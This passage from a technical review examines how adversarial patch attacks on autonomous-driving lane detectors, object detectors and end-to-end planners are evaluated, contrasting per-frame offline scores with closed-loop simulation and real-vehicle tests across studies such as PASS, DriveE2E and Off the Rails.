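PSLD therefore estimates how far an error in a single frame pushes the car off course.

Sato and Chen tested four lane detectors on 100 one-second clips of highway-speed driving, with openpilot's steering software. They created new camera images by warping the recorded ones to match the car's simulated position. The attack was a patterned patch on the road, 3.6 meters wide and 36 meters long. The correlations in the table run from −1 to 1, and each covers the 100 clips:

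| Lane detector | Accuracy under attack | Average E2E-LD under attack | Correlation of accuracy with E2E-LD | Correlation of PSLD with E2E-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| UltraFast | 60% | 0.58 m | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Lower E2E-LD is better, so a useful accuracy score should have a correlation with it close to −1. Under attack, the strongest correlation was −0.27, so accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in drift. SCNN had the highest accuracy, but PolyLaneNet drifted least despite having the second-lowest accuracy.

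Without an attack, the correlations between accuracy and drift were between −0.57 and −0.65. Sato and Chen interpret these negative values as a serious defect and suggest that improvements in accuracy may have made driving worse. They seem to have misread the sign, since a negative correlation means that the car drifted less when accuracy was higher. Their appendix supports this reading, because lane-position errors measured in meters correlate positively with drift. The better conclusion is that accuracy predicted drift fairly well in normal driving but was nearly useless under attack.

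PSLD did much better under attack, but the test gave it an advantage because the attacked images came from the simulated drive, after the car had begun to drift. Calculating PSLD therefore required much of the closed-loop simulation it is meant to replace. For the tests without an attack, Sato and Chen used the original recordings, and the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.93.

### Early comparisons of offline and online tests

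Researchers compared offline scores with simulated driving before either of these metrics existed. The studies from 2018 to 2023 explain why offline scores and simulated driving results can disagree, although the models they tested are now old.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks to steer directly from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The offline score was the average difference between a network's steering angle and that of an expert driver in recorded data. The online scores came from 25 trips per evaluation and included the share of trips completed and the distance driven between infractions. The offline score correlated only weakly with the online scores. Two networks with the same prediction error could drive very differently, and one with a very low error could be "catastrophically bad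 at actual driving".

One reason is that an average discards the order of the errors, just as it does with missed frames. Suppose two networks are each off by one degree in every frame, so their average errors are identical. One alternates between left and right and weaves slightly within its lane, while the other always errs to the left and eventually leaves the road. Codevilla and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the signed errors over several frames, weighted by speed, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. The best of their alternative metrics had a correlation with driving performance over 60% higher than that of the usual mean squared error.

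Prediction errors also tracked driving performance more closely when measured on images from side-facing cameras than on images from the forward camera alone. This is probably because an expert's forward camera rarely records what a car sees after it has strayed off course, which is when a weak network fails. An attack can cause the same problem by pushing the car into positions that the recording does not contain.

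Software-testing researchers have studied whether offline tests can find the same failures as online ones. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes itself as the first empirical study of the question. A follow-up by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, found that it could not. In that study, offline tests missed many of the safety violations that online tests found, so a good offline result was not reassuring, but large offline errors always led to severe violations online. According to a summary in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* by Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), Stocco and colleagues later replicated the work with an improved method and found a closer relationship between the two kinds of test.

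Schreier and colleagues got much more encouraging results for object detectors. They trained eight types of LiDAR detector, saved each at two stages of training and connected the resulting 16 detectors to the same tracker and planner. Each one drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense CARLA traffic. The table shows how strongly five offline scores correlated with CARLA's driving score and with the number of collisions, ignoring the sign:

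| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision, weighted by direction accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the path's final point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two scores based on changes in the path are planner-centric, like PKL, which the study did not test. They did worse than plain average precision, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. Weighting average precision by the inverse of each object's distance, so that near objects count more, is much simpler and predicted collisions best. It raised the correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered the correlation with the driving score.

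With only 16 detectors, the ranking of the scores is uncertain. Rough 95% intervals for the correlation with the driving score are 0.51 to 0.93 for average precision and 0.62 to 0.95 for the nuScenes score. The 16 detectors are also eight pairs, each consisting of two stages of the same detector, which are likely to behave alike. Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from logs of the closed-loop drives, so both kinds of score describe the same traffic. Scores from a separate dataset might predict driving less well. However, the offline scores took only about four minutes per detector, while the driving test took three days.

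The high correlations do not hold under attack, so a score that ranks detectors well in normal driving may rank attacks badly. The 16 detectors made ordinary mistakes, and a detector that is worse overall tends to miss more of everything, including the cars that affect driving. An attack breaks that pattern by concentrating errors in particular places. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, faint noise lowered average precision far more than a patch did, but only the patch made driving clearly less safe. Sato and Chen saw a similar change in lane detection, where accuracy correlated moderately with drift until the attack began.

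### Planning error and driving in DriveE2E

Newer work has moved to end-to-end models, whose usual open-loop score is the average distance between the planned positions and where the recorded car actually went. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, measured both this error and closed-loop driving. They rebuilt 15 real intersections in CARLA and filled them with traffic from 800 recorded scenes. The five main models in their comparison performed as follows:

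| Model | Average planning error | Trips completed without a collision or violation | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35.0% | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 29.6% | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47.0% | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10.0% | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1.0% | 29.0 |

Open-loop error separated the bad models from the better ones but misranked the best three. UniAD drove best by a wide margin despite having the largest error of the three. The rank correlation between planning error and completed trips (counting a lower error as better) is 0.7 for all five models and −0.5 for the top three, although five models are too few for a precise estimate.

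If an attack raises the planning error by 20 centimeters, that is only weak evidence that it makes driving worse. VAD and UniAD differ by about that much, and the one with the lower error drives worse. A rise of several meters would be much stronger evidence.

Yu and colleagues also compared versions of UniAD saved during training. The planning error hardly changed between versions and did not follow the closed-loop results. An open-loop collision rate did follow them, but it fluctuated much more.

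AD-MLP plans only from the car's own past motion, so no camera attack could change its output, and an open-loop robustness test would give it a perfect result. In earlier work, a similar model also achieved a low planning error on nuScenes, where most of the driving is simple. In closed-loop driving, however, AD-MLP completed 1% of its trips. Robustness figures are therefore meaningful only alongside evidence that the unattacked model can drive.

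Time is also less of an obstacle to closed-loop testing than it was. UniAD took 103 seconds per scene, so the 200 validation scenes would take about six hours.

### Success rates for planners without a detector

An end-to-end model may have no separate detector whose misses researchers can count, so they can define an attack's success by its effect on the model's driving plan. The resulting success rate is more closely related to driving than a per-frame detection rate, but it can be just as misleading.

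Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. The network gives each candidate a score, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The attack, called DERAIL, alters the camera images so that an unsafe path wins. The team tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, which rates each plan from 0 to 1:

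plan score = no collision × stays on the road × weighted sum of the other measures

The first two terms are either 0 or 1, so an at-fault collision or leaving the road makes the whole score zero. The other measures include progress, comfort and time-to-collision.

Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it lowers this score by any amount. In one test on a single driving log, they added an unoptimized patch with a random texture. The GTRS-Aug planner's score fell by 0.01% and its collision rate stayed at 16.67%, but the attack success rate was 100%, which they call "spurious". They also say that the random patch left collision rates unchanged for all four planners, but their table shows an increase from 16.67% to 25% for one of them, DiffusionDrive. That increase may be a single scene, since all the collision rates in this test are multiples of one-twelfth.

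The success rates on this log are always either 0% or 100%, which suggests that the team counted whole logs, not scenes. The larger test fits this too, because every success rate in it is a whole number of sixty-sevenths. Its results show that the problem is not limited to one unlucky log:

| Planner | Collision rate, no patch | Random patch: ASR | Random patch: collision rate | Optimized patch: ASR | Optimized patch: collision rate |
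|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 44.8% | 2.2% | 68.7% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 55.2% | 9.2% | 61.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 47.8% | 2.6% | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 41.8% | 0.7% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The random patch "succeeded" 47% of the time on average. A harmless change would probably do about as well, since almost any change to an image moves the score slightly and lowers it about half the time. The success rate also understates the danger of the optimized patch. For GTRS-Aug, the success rate was only 3 percentage points higher with the optimized patch than with the random one, a difference of two logs out of 67, while the collision rate more than tripled.

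Per-frame scores have the same flaw, since an ordinary stop sign can also count as a successful attack. Both rates reduce a measurement to yes or no, regardless of whether the change was large enough to matter.

A high success rate can even accompany fewer collisions. In a separate test that altered the pixels of the front camera's image, an attack on GTRS-Dense's image encoder succeeded 90% of the time, but the collision rate fell from 7.9% to 5.7%. The attack was still harmful because the share of plans that left the road rose from 1% to 10%, but the success rate did not distinguish between these kinds of failure.

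The collision rates in *Off the Rails* are also offline scores in the sense that the planner works from recorded images. The paper calls the evaluation closed-loop because a simulated car follows the planned path. But the planner receives no new images as that car moves, so it cannot correct a bad choice.

A planner-level success rate would be more useful if it counted only scenes where the plan was safe without the attack but led to a collision or left the road under attack, and if the same rate were reported for a random patch. By this measure, the random patch would probably have scored zero on the log where GTRS-Aug's success rate was 100%, unless it had prevented one collision and caused another.

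## Closed-loop test setups and how far their results carry

To run a closed-loop test in simulation, researchers have to model the road, the sensors, the attack, the driving stack and the car. An error in any of these models can change whether the car stops.

### One run, step by step

PASS, the platform from Shen and colleagues' stop-sign case study, shows how such a test works. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *PASS*, describe its five parts: a driving stack, a simulated car and road, a bridge that carries data between them, plugins for attacks and defenses, and a library of metrics. A run with an altered stop sign works like this:

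1. A scenario file sets the car's starting position, its sensors, the road and the other road users.
2. A plugin places the altered sign in the simulated world.
3. The simulator renders what the car's camera would record, and the bridge passes the image to the driving stack.
4. The stack detects and tracks the sign, plans a path and speed, and computes commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Detection, tracking and planning run 20 times a second, and control runs 100 times a second.
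5. The bridge returns the commands to the simulator, whose vehicle model calculates the car's new speed and position. At 25 mph, the car moves about 56 centimeters between images.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the run ends.
7. The metric library collects data from the other parts and calculates the driving outcome, along with component scores such as the share of missed frames.

The altered sign enters at the start of the chain, so its effect must pass through the camera, the detector and everything after them. PASS can also change sensor data on the bridge, for example by adding false LiDAR points, or replace a component inside the stack, for example with a backdoored detector. These shortcuts save work, but they assume that an attacker could produce the same false data, or gain the same access, on a real car.

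Simulators also differ in how they handle time. The tests in *AD²* ran CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software before advancing. This makes runs easier to repeat, but no simulated time passes while the software processes an image, even if that takes a full second. An attack that only slows perception would therefore look harmless. To measure its effect, researchers have to add the delay explicitly or let the simulator run in real time.

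### A modular pipeline or all of Apollo

In PASS, researchers can either assemble a modular driving pipeline by listing the components they want in a configuration file or run a complete stack such as Apollo or Autoware.

The stop-sign study used the modular pipeline, which let Shen and colleagues pair each attack with the detector it was designed for. A complete stack such as Apollo has its own detector, so an attack designed for YOLOv2 might fail against it because the pattern did not transfer to that detector. The test would then provide little evidence about tracking or planning.

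The drawback of a modular pipeline is that the researchers decide how it drives. Shen and colleagues built three versions. One looks up the car's GPS position on a map and uses the distance to the next intersection as the distance to the sign. Another estimates the distance from the sign's size in the image. The third combines the camera's detections with stop signs stored in the map, so hiding the sign from the camera may have no effect if the map is correct. The planner also speeds up again if the tracker drops the sign while the car is slowing down. A planner that finished every stop it had begun would be much harder to attack.

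Two hacking contests in 2020 and 2021 were built on an early version of PASS and attracted over 100 teams. In the "invisible truck" challenge, teams designed a patch for the side of a truck and scored only if the car crashed into the truck. One patch had a success rate of over 60% against the detector, but the tracker kept tracking the truck and the car did not crash. Only a few patches hid the truck long enough to cause a collision.

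### PASS, SVL and newer platforms

PASS relied on LG's driving simulator, SVL (also called LGSVL). LG suspended active development of SVL in January 2022, three months before Hu and colleagues presented PASS at a workshop. Researchers, including Wang and colleagues in 2023, kept using SVL. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Advancing Software Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a researcher at UC Irvine maintains a key dependency to keep the simulator usable.

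Shen et al. and Hu et al. both promised to open-source the whole platform, but in November 2025 the project's website still offered the code only to invited collaborators. A student at UC Irvine is building on PASS to generate adversarial scenarios for Autoware in CARLA. Researchers there are also designing CADRI, a shared cloud service for driving tests that would spare other groups the cost of specialized hardware.

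*METADV* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes a more ambitious platform, MetAdv, which is built on CARLA. Its top layer is a common programming interface for attacks and tests, the middle layer runs the simulation, and the bottom layer sends commands to physical vehicles. The platform includes 23 digital attacks, which alter sensor data directly, and 10 physical attacks, which change the surfaces of objects. It supports driving systems including Apollo, openpilot, four end-to-end models and commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng.

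MetAdv can also include a human driver. On a real car, it records each time the driver takes over, so researchers can compare takeover rates with and without an attack. The takeover rate is a practical metric for tests that have to end before a crash. But it also depends on how cautious the driver is, and after a takeover researchers can't see what the car would have done next. The three-page paper reports no test results, so it gives no evidence that MetAdv's simulations match what the real cars do.

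*PCLA* (2025) describes software that runs driving agents from CARLA's public benchmark in any CARLA scenario. Researchers can switch agents without changing the CARLA version or their programming environment, which makes it much easier to repeat an attack on several systems.

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Driving in Corner Case* that images from ordinary simulators look too artificial to evaluate models trained on real images, so they used an image generator to turn each simulated traffic situation into realistic camera views. They tested UniAD and VAD against vehicles that drive dangerously, but did not test attacks on perception.

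Adapting this platform to sticker attacks would take more work. The generator receives the positions of objects and lane markings but not the exact pattern on a sign, and its images would have to reproduce an adversarial pattern in detail. The driving model also gets only two sets of images a second, so a car at 30 mph would travel almost 7 meters between them.

### Rendering, injection and real cars

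Researchers can bring an attack into a closed-loop test by rendering it in the simulator, by injecting detection rates measured elsewhere, or by putting it in front of a real car:

| Method | Taken from the real world | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | Usually only the attack pattern | The detector responds to the rendered object as it would to the real one |
| Injecting detection rates | How often the detector misses the object at each distance | The measured rates apply to every simulated approach, and the misses come in a realistic order |
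| Real vehicle | The car, its sensors and the attacked object | The car, site and speed represent ordinary driving |

Rendering preserves the connection between the car's motion and what its camera records. If the car brakes or drifts to one side, the sign's size and angle change in the next image, and the detector's misses cluster according to the rendered scene. The main weakness is that rendered images can differ from real ones. A printer may distort colors that the simulator reproduces exactly, and the test would then overstate the attack's effect. The detector may also be worse at finding any rendered sign, but a run with an ordinary sign would reveal that.

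Injection avoids artificial images. But Wang and colleagues took the sign's true position from the simulator and only dropped some detections, so every remaining detection was perfectly accurate. A real detector under attack might also misplace the sign or report it as something else.

The measured rates also depend on the filming conditions, and Wang and colleagues filmed with a phone on sunny days. The simulation applies these rates even if the simulated car's camera, speed or lane position would have produced different ones. Because each distance range has a single rate, the simulated miss rate can also jump when the car crosses from one range to the next.

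Safety researchers use injection too. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) replaced simulated sensors with statistical models of perception errors, developed using Apollo and nuScenes recordings. They ran the models in SVL to compare cars with a camera, a LiDAR or both. The tests also exposed limitations in current perception metrics.

### How much the order of misses matters

Extending the earlier formula for a run of detections shows how much it matters that random dropping treats the frames within a distance range as independent. Let d be the overall detection rate and s the chance that a detection in one frame is followed by another in the next. The chance of at least H consecutive detections within N frames, where N is between H and 2H, is:

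d × s^(H−1) × [1 + (N − H)(1 − s)]

If frames are independent, s equals d and this expression reduces to the earlier formula. The same expression works for runs of misses, with the miss rate in place of d and R in place of H.

The next table compares independent frames with frames in which each run lasts 10 frames on average, or half a second. The first row is the earlier example of the redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 30 mph (H = 4), and the second is a made-up case with Apollo's setting of R = 6:

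| Event | Independent frames | Runs of half a second |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker registers the sign within 7 frames (detected in 52.8% of frames) | 19% | 50% |
| The tracker loses a known sign within 12 frames (missed in 50% of frames) | 6% | 47% |

Clustering helps the car in the first case and the attacker in the second.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a better way to inject misses. The object switches between a "detected" and a "missed" state, and researchers set the share of time it spends in each state and the average time before it switches. The experiments used average durations of up to 10 seconds and ran every setting at least 30 times. To apply this model to an attack, researchers would only need to measure the miss rate and how long consecutive detections and misses last in their videos. They could also replay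 a recorded sequence of detections and misses according to the car's distance from the sign, but they would need many videos to avoid testing the same sequence repeatedly.

### What a real vehicle adds

Tests on a real car don't have to model its camera, brakes or tires. Shen and colleagues rate real-vehicle tests highest for fidelity, but simulation better on cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility. PASS uses real vehicles mainly to improve the simulator. The PASS team has a Lincoln MKZ and a full-size test chassis, both equipped with sensors for highly automated driving.

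Even a test with a real vehicle may not be a complete system-level test. In some experiments the software controls only the steering. Some tests of commercial cars do not measure how the car drives. Wang, Xie and colleagues, for example, checked which signs appeared on the dashboard. Researchers also cannot let a car hit a pedestrian, so they have to use a dummy or low speeds. Low speeds shorten the braking distance, which can change the result.

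Some setups combine real and simulated parts. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car moves through real space but receives simulated sensor data. Mixed reality keeps the real sensor data and adds virtual objects to it, so a car on an empty track could react to a virtual pedestrian in a patterned shirt. The car's real brakes would determine whether it stopped in time, and nobody would be at risk. But the shirt's pattern would be rendered, so the test could not show whether a printed pattern works.

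### Evidence from simulator and road

Shen and colleagues used ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues' stop-sign attack, to compare their simulator with real driving. They drove toward a printed sign 20 times, starting from 300 feet (91 meters) away, and recorded the detector's confidence that the sign was a stop sign. They then correlated the confidence scores from each drive with those from one simulated drive on a similar road. The correlations averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, and all were statistically significant.

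They concluded that the simulator was accurate enough for evaluating attacks of this type. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, for one attack on one detector, detection confidence rises and falls in roughly similar places in the simulator and on the road. A correlation does not show whether the values match. If the simulated confidence were always 0.2 lower than the real one, the correlation would still be 1, but with the study's threshold of 0.3, a sign with a real confidence of 0.4 would be detected on the road and missed in the simulator.

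Distance could also produce much of the correlation. Detectors usually become more confident as a sign gets closer and looks larger, both on the road and in a simulator, so two traces could be similar even if the simulator misrepresented the attack. Repeating the comparison with an ordinary sign would help separate the two effects. The 20 correlations are also not independent tests of the simulator, because they all use the same simulated drive.

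A second, more relevant check used the 15 combinations of distance and angle at which Chen and colleagues had reported whether their attack succeeded. The simulated results matched theirs at 14 of the 15, with 12 successes instead of 11. This is encouraging, but it covers the same attack and again only the detector. Neither check tests whether the simulated car brakes like a real one or whether a run that ends in a violation in simulation would also end in one on the road.

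Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which driving results in the SVL simulator correlated with physical tests. They still replaced the simulator's detections with detection rates measured on a real road, which suggests that they did not fully trust its images.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) gives more direct evidence. It compares real drives of a small robot car around indoor tracks with obstacles to the same tests in pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality. The road layouts and obstacle positions matched across setups, and the tests covered both a modular and an end-to-end driving system. Pure simulation underestimated how much real driving varies. Some failures did not carry over from one setup to another, and mixed reality reproduced real failures best. Differences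 in what the car perceived affected its behavior more than differences in how it moved.

These tests involved no attacks and used a small car on a 4-meter track, so the results may not carry over to a sedan at 30 mph. If the pattern does hold for full-size cars, simulators are least accurate in the part of the system that perception attacks target. That would favor injecting detections measured on a real road over rendering the scene, provided that the missed detections also occur in a realistic order.

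*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., October 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. Although 94% report some validation or measurement, only 61 studies (26%) report more than one of the following: how closely the sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. The other studies cannot show whether more realistic images also lead to more accurate predictions of crashes.

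According to the review, a simulator causes false confidence if it misses failures that happen on the road, and false alarms if it produces failures that do not. In an attack study, false confidence means dismissing an attack that would work on a real car. The stop-sign finding of "no violations" could reflect this error, while the high violation rates for the redesigned attacks could include false alarms. Earlier research cited in the review found that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, so repeating a test in a second simulator is a useful check even without a real car.

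### Objections to system-level scores

Doubts about simulators lead to a broader objection, that a system-level score depends as much on the test as on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the braking rate alone determined whether the original FTE sign led to violations, and a different planner or a longer sign memory could change the result again. But the danger on a real road also depends on these factors, which a per-frame score does not measure. It is therefore sensible to vary these settings and report all the results.

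Such a parameter sweep is practical in simulation. The PASS case study defined 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. Testing each combination with three trackers, two braking rates and three detectors would make 810 settings, or 8,100 runs if each setting were repeated ten times. If each run took one minute, a single computer would finish in less than six days.

Hu and colleagues also call for shared scenarios and metrics so that results can be compared between papers. PASS has 45 scenarios for stop signs and almost 1,000 for traffic lights. Researchers could tune an attack or a defense to a fixed set of scenarios, so the organizers of a shared benchmark should keep some of them private.

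The objection that open-source stacks may not resemble commercial ones is harder to answer. For example, the standard trackers in these experiments have nothing like the sign memory found in commercial cars. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are limited to the setup they tested and call for measurements on commercial systems. Hu and colleagues likewise rank adding more driving-system designs, especially commercial ones, first on their list of improvements. Until such tests exist, a result from a research pipeline applies to that pipeline and to stacks that work similarly. Detector scores have the same problem, since most also come from open-source models.

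The effort of closed-loop testing is a weaker objection to it than when few groups had a working simulator setup, but the computing requirements can still be a barrier. Of the five winning teams that gave feedback on PASS after the 2021 contest, two asked for an online version because it needed so much hardware. Reproducing the attacks also takes work, often without the original code. Shen and colleagues found that only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences had released their code, compared with over half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Wang and colleagues asked for the code of every stop-sign attack they tested and got none, although one team shared its images. Researchers who publish their patterns and detection rates at each distance would save others much of this work, even if they never run a simulator.

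A result of "no effect" may also mean that the attack was too weak, rather than that the car is safe. Wang and colleagues' redesigned attacks combined two changes, realistic sign sizes and a focus on the critical range. Each change alone gave an average violation rate of 20% to 28%, compared with about 70% for both together. Against YOLOv5 at 30 mph, neither change alone caused any violations, but the combination usually did.

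Security researchers usually test defenses with adaptive attacks, which take the whole defense into account. For a driving stack, the attacker should know about the tracker, the planner and the brakes as well as the detector. A report of "no effect" should state what the attacker knew and how many runs it covers, since ten runs with no effect are weak evidence.

Running the test with a detector that always misses the sign would also help. If the car still stops, perhaps because the map contains the sign, no hiding attack could have succeeded in that setup, so the result doesn't measure the attack's strength. This control takes only a few extra runs.

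Component tests are worth keeping mainly because they find faults earlier and show where those faults are. Engineers can test a new detector on recorded images before the rest of the stack is ready. If a car runs a stop sign in a full-system test, the cause could be the detector, the tracker, the distance estimate or the planner. A safe stop can be just as hard to interpret, because the system may keep a sign in memory long enough to make up for a detector that fails badly. If a software update later shortened that memory, the same detector failures could cause the car to run the sign.

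System-level tests can also leave whole modules unexamined. None of the attacks Shen and colleagues surveyed targeted prediction or planning. To test those modules separately, they suggest leaving perception intact and having the attacker control a real road user, such as another car, so that any mistake must come from later in the stack.

Defenses also need measurements at both levels. In the closed-loop tests of *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a defense called PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs, including runs where the attack did not change how the car drove. A driving score could not have shown that the defense worked in those runs, because there was no harm to prevent.

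The two kinds of test therefore work best together, and a simulator can record both in the same run. For each frame, researchers can save whether the detector found the object, whether the tracker was still tracking it, and the planner's command. If the car crashes, they can repeat the run with perfect detections. If the car then stops in time, the missed detections caused the crash, and the saved frames show which ones.

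Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced how errors pass from one module to the next. They identified 12 attack routes that earlier research had overlooked and confirmed several of them in small experiments. Neither a crash count alone nor a detector's miss rate would have revealed these routes.
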